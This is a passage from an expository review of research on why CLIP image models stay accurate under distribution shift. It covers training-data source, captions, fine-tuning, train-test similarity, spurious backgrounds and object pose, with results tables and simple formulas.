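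They then trained a small CLIP model on the photographs and text, and trained the same image encoder, a type of ResNet-50, on the photographs and class labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent. It includes networks trained on only some of the labelled photographs, so that models can be compared at similar ImageNet accuracy.

| Trained on | Share of photographs | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
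|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | all | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels | 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels | 40% | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels | all | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

The caption-trained network's ImageNet accuracy lies between those of the networks trained on 30 and 40 per cent of the labels. If captions had made it more robust, it should have beaten both on the shifted sets. It did so only on ObjectNet, by 1 to 3 points, and did worse than both on sketches. Fang and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of training followed roughly the same trend.

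The Flickr dataset may have contained too little text to learn much language from. To test this, the researchers paired an untrained image encoder with OpenAI's text encoder, which had already been trained on 400 million image-text pairs. With the text encoder frozen, ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5 to 38.3 per cent. Accuracy on the shifted sets rose by about as much as the trend predicted, so effective robustness did not improve.

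Free-text captions were also a poor way to teach these classes. When Fang and colleagues replaced every caption with "A photo of a" plus the class name, accuracy rose to 50.5 per cent, slightly above the label-trained network's, but effective robustness did not improve.

### Captioned pictures without a language model

The next experiment took the opposite approach, starting with images that do make CLIP robust and removing the language model. The images came from YFCC-15M, which contains nearly 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on this dataset have higher effective robustness than networks trained on ImageNet.

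Fang and colleagues started with a vision transformer trained on the YFCC images, without their captions, using SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same picture. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. They labelled a picture with a class if its caption contained exactly one class name, and discarded the rest. They fine-tuned the network as an ordinary classifier on the remaining 1.7 million pictures, 11 per cent of the total.

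The classifier scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and 18.8 per cent on average across the shifted sets. A CLIP model with the same architecture, trained on all the images and captions, scored 37.9 and 19.9 per cent. The two had similar effective robustness, so a network can gain robustness from these images without a text encoder. But the labels still came from captions, so the experiment did not remove language altogether.

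### Prompts and contrastive losses

Fang and colleagues also tested more than a hundred variations of the sentences that describe the classes at test time, including bare class names, synonyms and random words. The wording often changed accuracy a great deal. Some versions increased effective robustness, but only because they made the model less accurate.

Random guessing can also shrink a network's drop in accuracy under distribution shift. Suppose a network scores 75 per cent on ImageNet and 63 per cent on ImageNetV2. If it guessed at random half the time, it would score about 37.5 and 31.5 per cent, so the drop would shrink from 12 points to 6 although the network had learned nothing. Effective robustness is therefore most informative when the networks being compared have similar standard accuracy.

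To test whether the contrastive loss explains CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues examined several networks trained on ImageNet by contrasting images with one another. These had little or no effective robustness. Masked autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct hidden parts of an image and use no contrastive loss, had somewhat more, but still much less than CLIP. The researchers could not explain where the masked autoencoders' robustness came from.

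The researchers concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the kinds of picture it trained on, after apparently ruling out the other four causes. The YFCC experiment supports this directly, because networks trained on YFCC pictures were more robust than networks trained on ImageNet, with or without a text encoder.

The experiments were small, though. OpenAI's training set has more than 800 times as many images as ImageNet-Captions and about 27 times as many as YFCC-15M. A benefit from captions would also be hard to detect in a network that recognises under 3 per cent of sketches. Using the transplanted text encoder partly addresses the concern about scale, but the image encoder paired with it was still trained on fewer than half a million photographs.

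Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness gains to a "more diverse" training distribution, but they did not measure diversity. They showed that networks trained on YFCC's images are more robust than networks trained on ImageNet's, but did not identify which property of the images causes this.

Captions can still matter indirectly, because they let OpenAI assemble a varied collection without labelling it by hand. But captions are not the only way to build a very large training set, as Google's JFT collection shows.

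### Pictures from different parts of the web

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether combining several collections of captioned images makes networks more robust, as it should if variety alone were responsible for robustness. They trained CLIP models with ResNet-50 image encoders on 5 to 15 million image-caption pairs from each of six sources: YFCC, LAION (which draws on web pages of all kinds), Conceptual Captions, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock.

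No source was best on every shifted set, so a single robustness score would hide differences between the sets. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while the Reddit pictures gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. The six sources performed almost the same on ImageNetV2.

Models trained on a mix of 7.5 million image-text pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had robustness between that of models trained on either source alone, rather than combining the advantages of both. The result was the same with all 30 million pairs, so it was not due to having fewer images from each source.

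Nguyen and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical explanation. Suppose a linear classifier has to separate two classes, and let θ be the direction that separates them in the training data. The corresponding directions in the standard and shifted test sets are θ_1 and θ_2. For test set k, with many features and many training pictures,

Φ⁻¹(acc_k) = cos(θ_k, θ) ρ_k ρ α / ξ

Φ⁻¹ rescales accuracy much as the logit does. The cosine measures how well the training and test directions align. ρ and ρ_k measure how cleanly the classes separate in the training set and in test set k, α increases with the number of training pictures, and ξ is the randomness that the training method adds. Dividing the equation for the shifted set by the one for the standard set gives the slope of the line:

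slope = cos(θ_2, θ) ρ_2 / (cos(θ_1, θ) ρ_1)

The slope does not depend on the number of training pictures or the training method, because both cancel out. If the two test sets are equally clean and the cosines are 0.9 for the standard set and 0.6 for the shifted one, the slope is 0.67. Training pictures with a cosine of 0.8 for both sets would give a slope of 1. A mixture of two datasets has a direction between theirs, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that its slope also lies between theirs. The model is linear, unlike real networks, but it reproduces the main experimental findings.

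However, language supervision can affect which kinds of picture a collection contains. LAION's creators used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to remove pairs whose image and caption embeddings had a similarity below 0.3. In the same mathematical setting, Nguyen and colleagues prove that filtering data with a more robust model makes the next model more robust. A network trained on LAION may therefore get some of its robustness from what the CLIP model learned from captions.

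The source of the training pictures also seems to matter more than their number in larger released models. Tu and colleagues compared 84 CLIP models on ImageNet photographs labelled for factors such as unusual pose, size or colour. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION image-text pairs followed the same trend, while models trained on OpenAI's collection followed a different one. LAION models did better when an object's shape was unusual, and OpenAI's did better with unusual poses and backgrounds.

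In the same study, CLIP models had more effective robustness than other networks on six of ten factors, including shape, texture and both larger and smaller objects. They had less on pose and partly visible objects, so their training pictures did not give them a general ability to cope with changed viewing conditions.

Differences between sources may shrink when all the collections are very large. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP-type models of the same size trained on different web collections. Their failure rates on ImageNet-R ranged only from 6.3 to 9.5 per cent. The paper suggests that handling artistic styles therefore depends little on the details of the training data. But all four collections were large sets of captioned web images, so the comparison does not show how models trained only on ImageNet-like photographs would perform.

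### The choice of reference test

Effective robustness also depends on which test set is used as the reference. ImageNet matches the training data of networks trained on ImageNet, but it is a shifted test for networks trained on YFCC or LAION. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that changing the reference can reverse which network appears more robust.

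They built a second reference test from YFCC images, with labels taken from the captions. When they predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, networks trained on YFCC looked more robust than networks trained on ImageNet, but the order reversed when they predicted it from YFCC accuracy. A network tends to do worse on a reference test unlike its training images, so its predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy is lower and easier to exceed.

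Shi and colleagues therefore predicted shifted accuracy from both reference accuracies, x and y, at once:

logit(β(x, y)) = w_x logit(x) + w_y logit(y) + b

The table shows the average effective robustness, in percentage points, of 14 CLIP models trained on up to 15 million LAION pairs:

| Shifted set | ImageNet as the only reference | ImageNet and LAION as references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
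| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 |

For networks trained on YFCC, the average fell from 2.6 to 0.8 points. Among models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22 per cent of the variation in ImageNet-R scores. Adding the second reference raised this to 98 per cent.

These results are consistent with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the training images are responsible for the gain, but they change its interpretation. A LAION model may do well on sketches because its wider training distribution makes them less unusual for it, rather than because it handles unusual images better in general.

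The two-reference method may correct too much. LAION probably contains many drawings and product pictures, and if its test set does too, accuracy on that set already measures part of a model's robustness. The method also needs a test set that matches the training pictures, so it cannot be used directly on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private. Shi and colleagues add that sketches and paintings may no longer count as shifted images for models trained on billions of web pictures, which raises the separate question of whether the test images were already familiar to the models.

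### Captions that describe variation

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that detailed captions and the contrastive loss improve robustness directly, in addition to any benefit from captions making pictures easier to collect.

If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a network that only has to output "cow" can rely on the grass, because grass is a fairly uniform green while cows vary in colour, size and posture. CLIP's loss also requires the network to tell cow pictures apart when their captions describe the animals differently, which encourages it to learn how cows vary.

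In the mathematical version, each picture belongs to class +1 or −1 and has two features. The core feature z_core (the cow) has the class as its mean and a variance of σ². The misleading feature z_spu (the grass) has very little variance and matches the class with probability p in training, but only half the time in the test. After contrastive training, the score for class +1 is approximately

(1 + σ²) z_core + (2p − 1) z_spu

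With σ² = 1 and p close to 1, the contrastively trained classifier gives the cow a weight of 2 and the grass a weight of 1. If a picture of class +1 has the wrong background, z_spu is about −1, so the classifier is right when 2 z_core − 1 is positive, or z_core is above 0.5. Since z_core has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the classifier is right for 69 per cent of such pictures. Ordinary training on labels gives the right answer for at most a third of them. Over the whole test set, accuracy is at least 81 per cent with contrastive training and at most 67 per cent with ordinary training, and no classifier could exceed 85 per cent.

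The same argument might apply to texture. An elephant's grey skin varies less than its outline, which changes with posture, so a network trained on labels could rely on the skin. Xue and colleagues mention texture as a possible misleading feature in ImageNet, but they do not measure shape bias.

Captions for images of one class can also help a model learn about another. If most pictures labelled "tree" show green leaves, a classifier may rely on green to recognize trees. Captions for pictures of wolves might mention the bare trees behind them, which gives CLIP examples of trees that aren't green. A classifier trained on the same pictures with only the label "wolf" gets no signal that they contain trees.

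Both mechanisms need captions that mention the relevant details, and the benefit disappears if the text only names the class. This may explain why ImageNet-Captions gave no gain. For example, one of its payphone photographs is titled "A Phone Call at Night", which barely describes the phone's appearance.

The experimental support is limited. Xue and colleagues used two sets of captioned photographs and mostly trained a three-layer network on top of pretrained encoders. Contrastive training gave higher effective robustness than training on labels, and replacing the captions with labels reduced it. But the caption-trained networks were less accurate than the label-trained ones on ImageNet and only about as accurate on the shifted sets. As with the prompts, the apparent gain may be partly due to lower standard accuracy.

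*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested this more directly by training CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles, and varying the mixture. Adding more styles made the ordinary classifiers more robust too, which is better evidence that variety helps than a comparison between two ready-made datasets. CLIP was still slightly more robust, especially when the training data included the test style only for classes that were not in the test. When the training data didn't include the test style at all, ordinary classifiers sometimes did as well as CLIP.

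Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, compared CLIP with DINO, which learns from images without text. They trained the same vision transformer with each method on the same 10 million web images, then trained a simple classifier on top. CLIP scored 65.8 per cent on ImageNet and 53.0 on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4 and 53.5, so both lost about 13 points. Captions did help with fine distinctions, such as those between car models, where CLIP scored 74.7 per cent and DINO 54.1.

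That study did not test sketches or paintings, where captions might matter more. Liu and colleagues examined pairs of images on which CLIP and DINO disagreed. CLIP tended to group images by the kind of object across styles, while DINO was more sensitive to colour and style but less affected by changes in orientation.

Gowda and colleagues added class descriptions to ordinary training and also found better accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Their method often improved accuracy on ordinary test images too, so the gain does not establish effective robustness. Informative captions seem able to improve robustness a little, but in the controlled comparisons their effect is much smaller than CLIP's advantage over networks trained on ImageNet.

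### The effect of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet but removes much of its effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues found in 2021 that effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. Effective robustness can fall even while accuracy on shifted data improves. When Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues fine-tuned their label-trained transformers, accuracy rose on both ImageNet and ObjectNet, but more on ImageNet.

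Shi and colleagues measured how fine-tuning on ImageNet changes the effective robustness of CLIP models trained on LAION. With ImageNet as the only reference, average effective robustness fell from 6.0 points to −1.3 after fine-tuning. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks, a method called WiSE-FT, gave 8.3 points. When LAION was added as a second reference, however, the fine-tuned models averaged 2.0 points and the original ones zero. The drop usually reported after fine-tuning therefore depends partly on using ImageNet as the only reference, because fine-tuning brings ImageNet into the models' training distribution.

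Training a new classifier on ImageNet can have a similar effect even when the image encoder is unchanged. Liu and colleagues did this with one of OpenAI's CLIP models, which then scored 79.5 per cent on ImageNet and 68.9 per cent on ImageNetV2. Meta's DINO model showed the same 10.6-point drop in the same test, whereas CLIP usually loses 6 points when it classifies images using sentences.

ViT-22B shows the same effect more clearly. Google's researchers kept its image encoder frozen and classified pictures in two ways. They trained a simple classifier on ImageNet labels, and they separately trained a text encoder on web captions so that the model could classify with sentences, as CLIP does. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

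| Model and classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's best CLIP, with sentences | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 77.2 | 72.3 |
| ViT-22B, with ImageNet classifier | 89.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | 83.8 | 74.3 |
| ViT-22B, with sentences | 85.9 | 80.9 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 87.6 |

ViT-22B scored 3.6 points lower on ImageNet but 13.3 points higher on ObjectNet when it classified images by matching them to sentences instead of using a classifier trained on ImageNet. Some of the gain may come from the slightly larger images used with sentences (288 pixels wide instead of 224). Both versions used the same image encoder, which had been trained on labels without captions. Its features evidently contained information about ObjectNet's turned and displaced objects that the ImageNet classifier did not use.

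## Whether the test images were already familiar

ImageNet-Sketch is a shifted test for networks trained on ImageNet because ImageNet contains very few sketches. LAION, the web collection behind many open CLIP models, contains millions of them. According to the familiarity hypothesis, CLIP does well on sketches, paintings and odd views because its training set included pictures of those kinds, so the tests are not really shifted for CLIP. Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's effective robustness to its training images. This finding fits the hypothesis but does not establish it, because a varied collection of photographs might also teach a network something that carries over to drawings it has never seen.

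"Familiar" covers several situations. Suppose CLIP correctly labels a test sketch of a dog. It could have succeeded in one of three ways:

- Recall: the training set contained that sketch or a near-duplicate, with a caption that mentioned a dog.
- Interpolation: the training set contained no copy, but it did contain sketches and it did contain dogs. It may have had other sketches of dogs, or only sketches of other things alongside photographs of dogs.
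- Transfer: the training set contained no sketches at all.

CLIP's success on the test images would show that it can handle a new kind of image only if it transferred what it had learned from other kinds. If it instead recalled similar images from its training data, its success would be almost no evidence of whether it uses shape.

### Removing close matches

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used the image encoder of one CLIP model to turn every test and training picture into an embedding e. They defined the similarity between a test picture t and a training set D as

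s(t, D) = max_{x in D} cos(e(t), e(x))

This is the cosine similarity between t and its nearest neighbour in D, and it is close to 1 if D contains a duplicate of t. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly labelled 35 per cent of the test sketches whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was about 0.38, and 69 per cent of those whose similarity was close to 1.

A plain, typical drawing of a dog probably has more close neighbours on the web and is also easier to recognise, so this correlation doesn't show that the neighbours caused the success. To test this, the researchers removed pictures from LAION and retrained CLIP. Removing the pictures most similar to the test sketches reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number at random.

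Exact recall can't account for much of CLIP's score. The researchers found near-duplicates of 3.1 per cent of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures in LAION, compared with 0.04 per cent in ImageNet's training set. If a duplicate raised the chance of a correct answer from 35 to 69 per cent, duplicates would add about one percentage point to accuracy on the whole test.

But LAION also contains many pictures that are not copies of the test images but are more similar to them than anything in ImageNet. To measure their effect, the researchers removed repeated and very similar pictures from LAION, which left about 200 million pairs, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test picture, they then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet picture was, so the remaining collection was no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. For example, if the closest ImageNet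 picture to a dog sketch had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION picture above 0.6.

They did this separately for six test sets and trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch each time. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the test set used for the pruning:

| Test set | LAION pictures removed | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 377,000 | 68.7 | 68.6 |
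| ImageNetV2 | 274,000 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 139,000 | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| ObjectNet | 266,000 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 |

Removing close matches from LAION noticeably lowered accuracy only on the two sets of artistic renditions, which were the only sets with millions of such matches. Even on those sets, CLIP kept most of its advantage over networks trained on ImageNet. The model trained without close matches to the sketches scored 68.3 per cent on ImageNet. A network trained on ImageNet with that accuracy would be expected to score about 14 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch, but this model scored 44.8 per cent. Its lead was therefore about 31 points, down from roughly 36 before the matches were removed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches contribute to CLIP's performance but are not the main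 reason for it.

They also pointed out that deleting the closest matches to a dog sketch leaves sketches of other animals and objects in the training set. CLIP could have learned from these how sketching changes an object's appearance, and combined that with what it learned about dogs from photographs. To rule this out, they would have had to remove every sketch, and they doubted that anyone could say exactly where a style begins and ends, such as whether a photograph of a tattooed arm counts as a sketch.

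### Removing whole styles

Much the same group attempted this a year later (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to texture. Photographs and realistic computer images that keep their fine texture counted as natural, while sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions.

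They used most of these labels to train programs that sorted the rest of LAION. They made the programs strict enough that 98 per cent of the pictures assigned to a style in a validation sample belonged to it. At least 7.9 per cent of the 200 million LAION pictures were renditions, compared with at least 0.4 per cent of ImageNet's. Renditions still made up at least 6.4 per cent of the collection that the 2023 study had pruned for all six test sets at once.

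The sorting produced two new datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million pictures and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. The researchers also cleaned the test sets, because several supposed tests of renditions included photographs. They then trained CLIP on three collections of 57 million pairs each. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions:

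| Training pictures | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions but none on natural images. On most of the rendition sets, it scored about 40% as high as a model trained on a random sample of equal size. This ratio hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures, which suggests that collecting more photographs would not close the gap.

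The 2023 study removed training pictures very like the particular test images and found that CLIP mostly didn't need them, whereas the 2024 study removed pictures in the same style and found that it largely did. These measurements are compatible, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues present the later result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. The later result challenges the broader idea that web-scale training had taught CLIP to handle styles it had not seen. Together, the studies suggest that CLIP's success on sketches and paintings is mostly interpolation, with a little recall.

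Some transfer from photographs to renditions may remain. The model trained on LAION-Natural scored 17.8 per cent on renditions, far better than guessing. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them, so training on photographs does help with drawings. However, if 2 per cent of LAION-Natural was misclassified, more than a million pictures with some drawn or painted content stayed in the training set. Some of the 17.8 per cent could therefore come from those pictures rather than from transfer.

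The texture criterion also links this experiment to the earlier ones on shape bias. Removing renditions is the reverse of training on repainted photographs, because it takes out the pictures in which texture helps least. The poor results on sketches are what one would expect from a network with little reason to rely on outlines.

Neither study explains CLIP's results on ObjectNet, where ordinary objects appear at unusual angles. Removing close matches lowered CLIP's score there by only 0.3 points. CLIP models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness on natural test sets, including ObjectNet, as models trained on all of LAION, so renditions are not the source of that robustness. Familiar viewpoints could still be the source, because neither study removed photographs taken from odd angles. The similarity measure might also miss such photographs. If an encoder gives upright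 and overturned chairs similar embeddings, the measure would not show that LAION has more overturned chairs than ImageNet.

### New combinations of style and object

Removing every rendition from LAION doesn't show how well CLIP can classify objects in a style it has seen applied only to other objects. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* tested this on a smaller scale with its controlled mixtures of photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. It used several of these styles in turn as the test style, each time with a fixed set of test classes. The table gives the results for sketches. Its "answer list" is the set of classes CLIP had to choose from.

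| Training pictures besides photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| All the other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| All the other styles, plus sketches of untested classes on the answer list | 28.1% |
| All the other styles, plus sketches of classes not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| All the other styles, plus sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding images in other styles, but no sketches, raised accuracy by more than 10 points. Those styles included doodles and clip art, which are also drawings, so sketches were not entirely outside the range of the training images. Whether the gain counts as transfer or interpolation depends on how finely one divides styles.

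Adding sketches of some classes on the answer list made the results slightly worse. The researchers suggest that CLIP learned to assume that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has seen sketched, and on the test those classes were available as wrong answers. When the added sketches showed unrelated classes instead, this shortcut no longer led to an available answer, and accuracy rose to 36.9 per cent. This gave CLIP about 70 per cent of the improvement that came from training on every style and on sketches of the tested classes.

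This could also explain the 2023 pruning result, because that training set still contained many sketches after pruning removed the closest matches. Success on a new combination would count as interpolation, but of a harder kind than recognising a dog sketch after training on many other dog sketches.

CLIP can also fail almost completely to combine a class it knows with a style it knows. It correctly labelled 50.7 per cent of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7 per cent of doodles from classes it had seen only in other styles. Removing the names of styles from the captions did not help. The network's intermediate layers processed doodles with fewer of the features they used for other styles. A network can thus learn to label both doodles and photographs of dogs without learning a single way to recognise a dog in both.

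### How often objects appear, alone and together

Coverage is also a matter of degree. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared CLIP's accuracy on a concept with how often the concept appears in the training set. Across five network designs and four training sets, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of frequency. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples adds 10 points, the next 10 points require another 90,000 examples.

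Frequency also matters for objects that never appeared together in training. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on such combinations and found that it tended to do better when each object had appeared more often in the training data. CLIP therefore doesn't need to have seen every pair of objects to handle new ones.

Even common objects become harder to recognise in unusual company. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how strongly two words go together in LAION's captions with pointwise mutual information:

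PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Suppose "broom" and "witch" each occur in one caption in 10,000. By chance, they would occur together in one caption in 100 million. If they actually occur together in one caption in a million, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is its natural logarithm, 4.6. Dividing by the separate frequencies prevents a pair from scoring low merely because one of its words is rare.

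The researchers generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet class with another object. CLIP was 14 points more accurate on the 5 per cent of pictures with the highest pointwise mutual information than on the 5 per cent with the lowest. Using a much larger model narrowed the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

An image generator might draw unusual pairs less clearly, which would exaggerate the gap. Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs, and the gap was still 10 points. Fine-tuning CLIP on such edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs but barely changed the correlation between PMI and accuracy on the generated pictures. The network had apparently learned to handle pasted objects rather than unusual pairs in general.

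### Animals against unusual backgrounds

A network can also rely on an animal's usual background, such as the grass behind the cows in Xue and colleagues' example. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal to measure how much CLIP relies on such cues. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. This left 7,174 "easy" and 5,926 "hard" photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

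This model recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow and 70.9 per cent on grass. Over the whole test, its accuracy fell from 67.1 per cent on the easy photographs to 37.0 per cent on the hard ones. OpenAI's CLIP model of the same design lost 23.5 points, and an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 lost 15.5.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. But they chose the photographs by looking for a CLIP model's failures, just as ImageNet-A's creators looked for a ResNet-50's, so the comparison favours ImageNet networks. The comparison still shows that CLIP's advantage on the usual shifted test sets is not a general resistance to misleading cues.

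Among models trained on LAION's 2 billion pairs, the drop shrank with model size, from 20.0 points for a ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest. More data from the same source made little difference. A ViT-B/16 trained on 400 million LAION pairs lost 20.9 points, only 0.9 more than the one trained on 2 billion. Models trained on more carefully filtered collections had smaller drops.

The study also disputes that CLIP's loss protects against misleading backgrounds. In Xue and colleagues' mathematical example, a contrastively trained network correctly labelled 69 per cent of cows on the wrong background. Wang and colleagues use a similar model but let the background signal be stronger than the animal's. If it is one and a half times as strong and the other numbers are unchanged, accuracy on those pictures falls to at most 50 per cent. The disagreement is therefore about how prominent backgrounds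 are in real pictures. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures whose background colours usually matched the object's class. Contrastive training was no more robust than ordinary training, even when the captions named the background colour.

It is uncertain how much of the drop on CounterAnimal comes from backgrounds. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) hid groups of patches from CLIP to find which parts of a picture most influenced its answer. They attributed only 6.2 per cent of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3 per cent on hard ones to the background. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by isolating the animal before classification. The gap between easy and hard photographs stayed at about 10 points for one strong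 CLIP model and 6 for another.

The error counts may understate the effect of backgrounds. If CLIP relies mainly on a spotted cat's appearance but the surrounding grass changes its answer from jaguar to cheetah, this method would still attribute the error to the cat. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of scene, CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 points on average, with some classes losing almost nothing and others more than 50 points. Editing can also damage the object, but the uneven losses suggest that CLIP recognises some objects largely without their usual surroundings and others only with help from them.

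## Tests of constancy across viewpoint, size, colour and lighting

Most of the tests so far changed the style of a picture or the surroundings of an object. A more direct test of constancy is to turn the object, move it further away or change the light. The network's response should stay the same under these changes but differ when the object is replaced with a different one.

### The same pieces in a different arrangement

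Doshi and colleagues tested the second requirement with visual anagrams. Each anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network that adds up local evidence regardless of position would respond almost identically to both pictures, so it could not name both animals.

The researchers made the pairs with a diffusion model. At each denoising step, the model predicted how the current image should change to look like a wolf. The program then rearranged the pieces, got a second prediction for an elephant, moved the pieces back and combined the two predictions. The finished pieces looked like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

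There are 72 pairs, which cover nine kinds of animal. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network names both pictures correctly. Guessing would give 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1 per cent. A network that got each picture right half the time would score about 25 per cent if its successes were independent. Scores varied widely across the 86 networks in the study, which included SigLIP, a successor to CLIP:

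| Network | Trained on | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet with nine-pixel patches | Labels | 2.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Images alone | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Captions | 77.8% |

People saw each picture for three-quarters of a second and then chose among nine icons. The best networks came close to the human score.

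The label-trained ViT-B/16 and SigLIP have the same type of architecture and almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76 and 75 per cent), but the label-trained ViT got 17 pairs right and SigLIP got 56. Part of this gap could come from how the researchers read the models' answers. They compared each picture with written category names for SigLIP, but used a classifier for ImageNet's classes for the label-trained ViT. ViT-22B had done much better on ObjectNet with sentences than with such a classifier. However, EVA-CLIP used an ImageNet classifier and still matched SigLIP's score, so the reading method can't explain the whole gap.

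The anagrams also look like paintings in black on grey, which puts networks trained on photographs at a disadvantage. But networks trained on repainted photographs did little better than ordinary ones, which suggests that the unfamiliar style was not the main problem.

Across the 86 networks, the configural shape score correlated at 0.64 with shape bias on cue-conflict images. The new score correlated more strongly than shape bias did with robustness to noise (0.81 against 0.62) and with reliance on the object over the background (0.76 against 0.32).

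Doshi and colleagues then restricted attention in DINOv2's middle layers. The score fell sharply when patches could attend only to those one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they could attend only to more distant ones. The label-trained ViT depended less on distant patches, although its patches can attend just as far, so the difference probably comes from training.

When pictures of two different animals shared the same pieces, ResNet-50 still represented them as more similar at the end of the network, but EVA-CLIP no longer did in its last layers. EVA-CLIP's output therefore depends much more than ResNet-50's on how the parts fit together. But the pictures are flat and show only one viewpoint, so a network could pass the test by learning the usual side view of an elephant.

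### Objects turned to unusual angles

Abbas and Deny (2022) tested changes of viewpoint in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, using computer models of 17 objects, including a tank, a park bench and a mountain bike. They rotated each object around one of three axes and placed it against two natural backgrounds and a plain grey one. A ResNet-50 recognised every object more than 90 per cent of the time when the object was nearly upright, so failures on the rotated objects should come mainly from the rotation.

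All 38 networks did worse once the objects were more than 10 degrees from upright, losing an average of 29.5 percentage points. The most robust network, a large CNN called Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, lost 14.5 points, and the least robust lost 45.5. Architecture made little difference, but networks trained on very large datasets did much better than the rest.

CLIP did not show the benefit that other networks got from large datasets. Abbas and Deny point out that, unlike the other networks with very large training sets, it had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes. Mentioning an unusual pose in the sentences describing the classes helped CLIP slightly.

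Size and training method also mattered. A smaller EfficientNet, trained by the same method on the same 300 million images, did no better than many networks trained on ImageNet-21K. Even with 3.6 billion Instagram images for training, the SWAG family of networks did not beat the larger EfficientNet. Unlike SWAG's training, the EfficientNet's included random rotations and shears of the whole picture.

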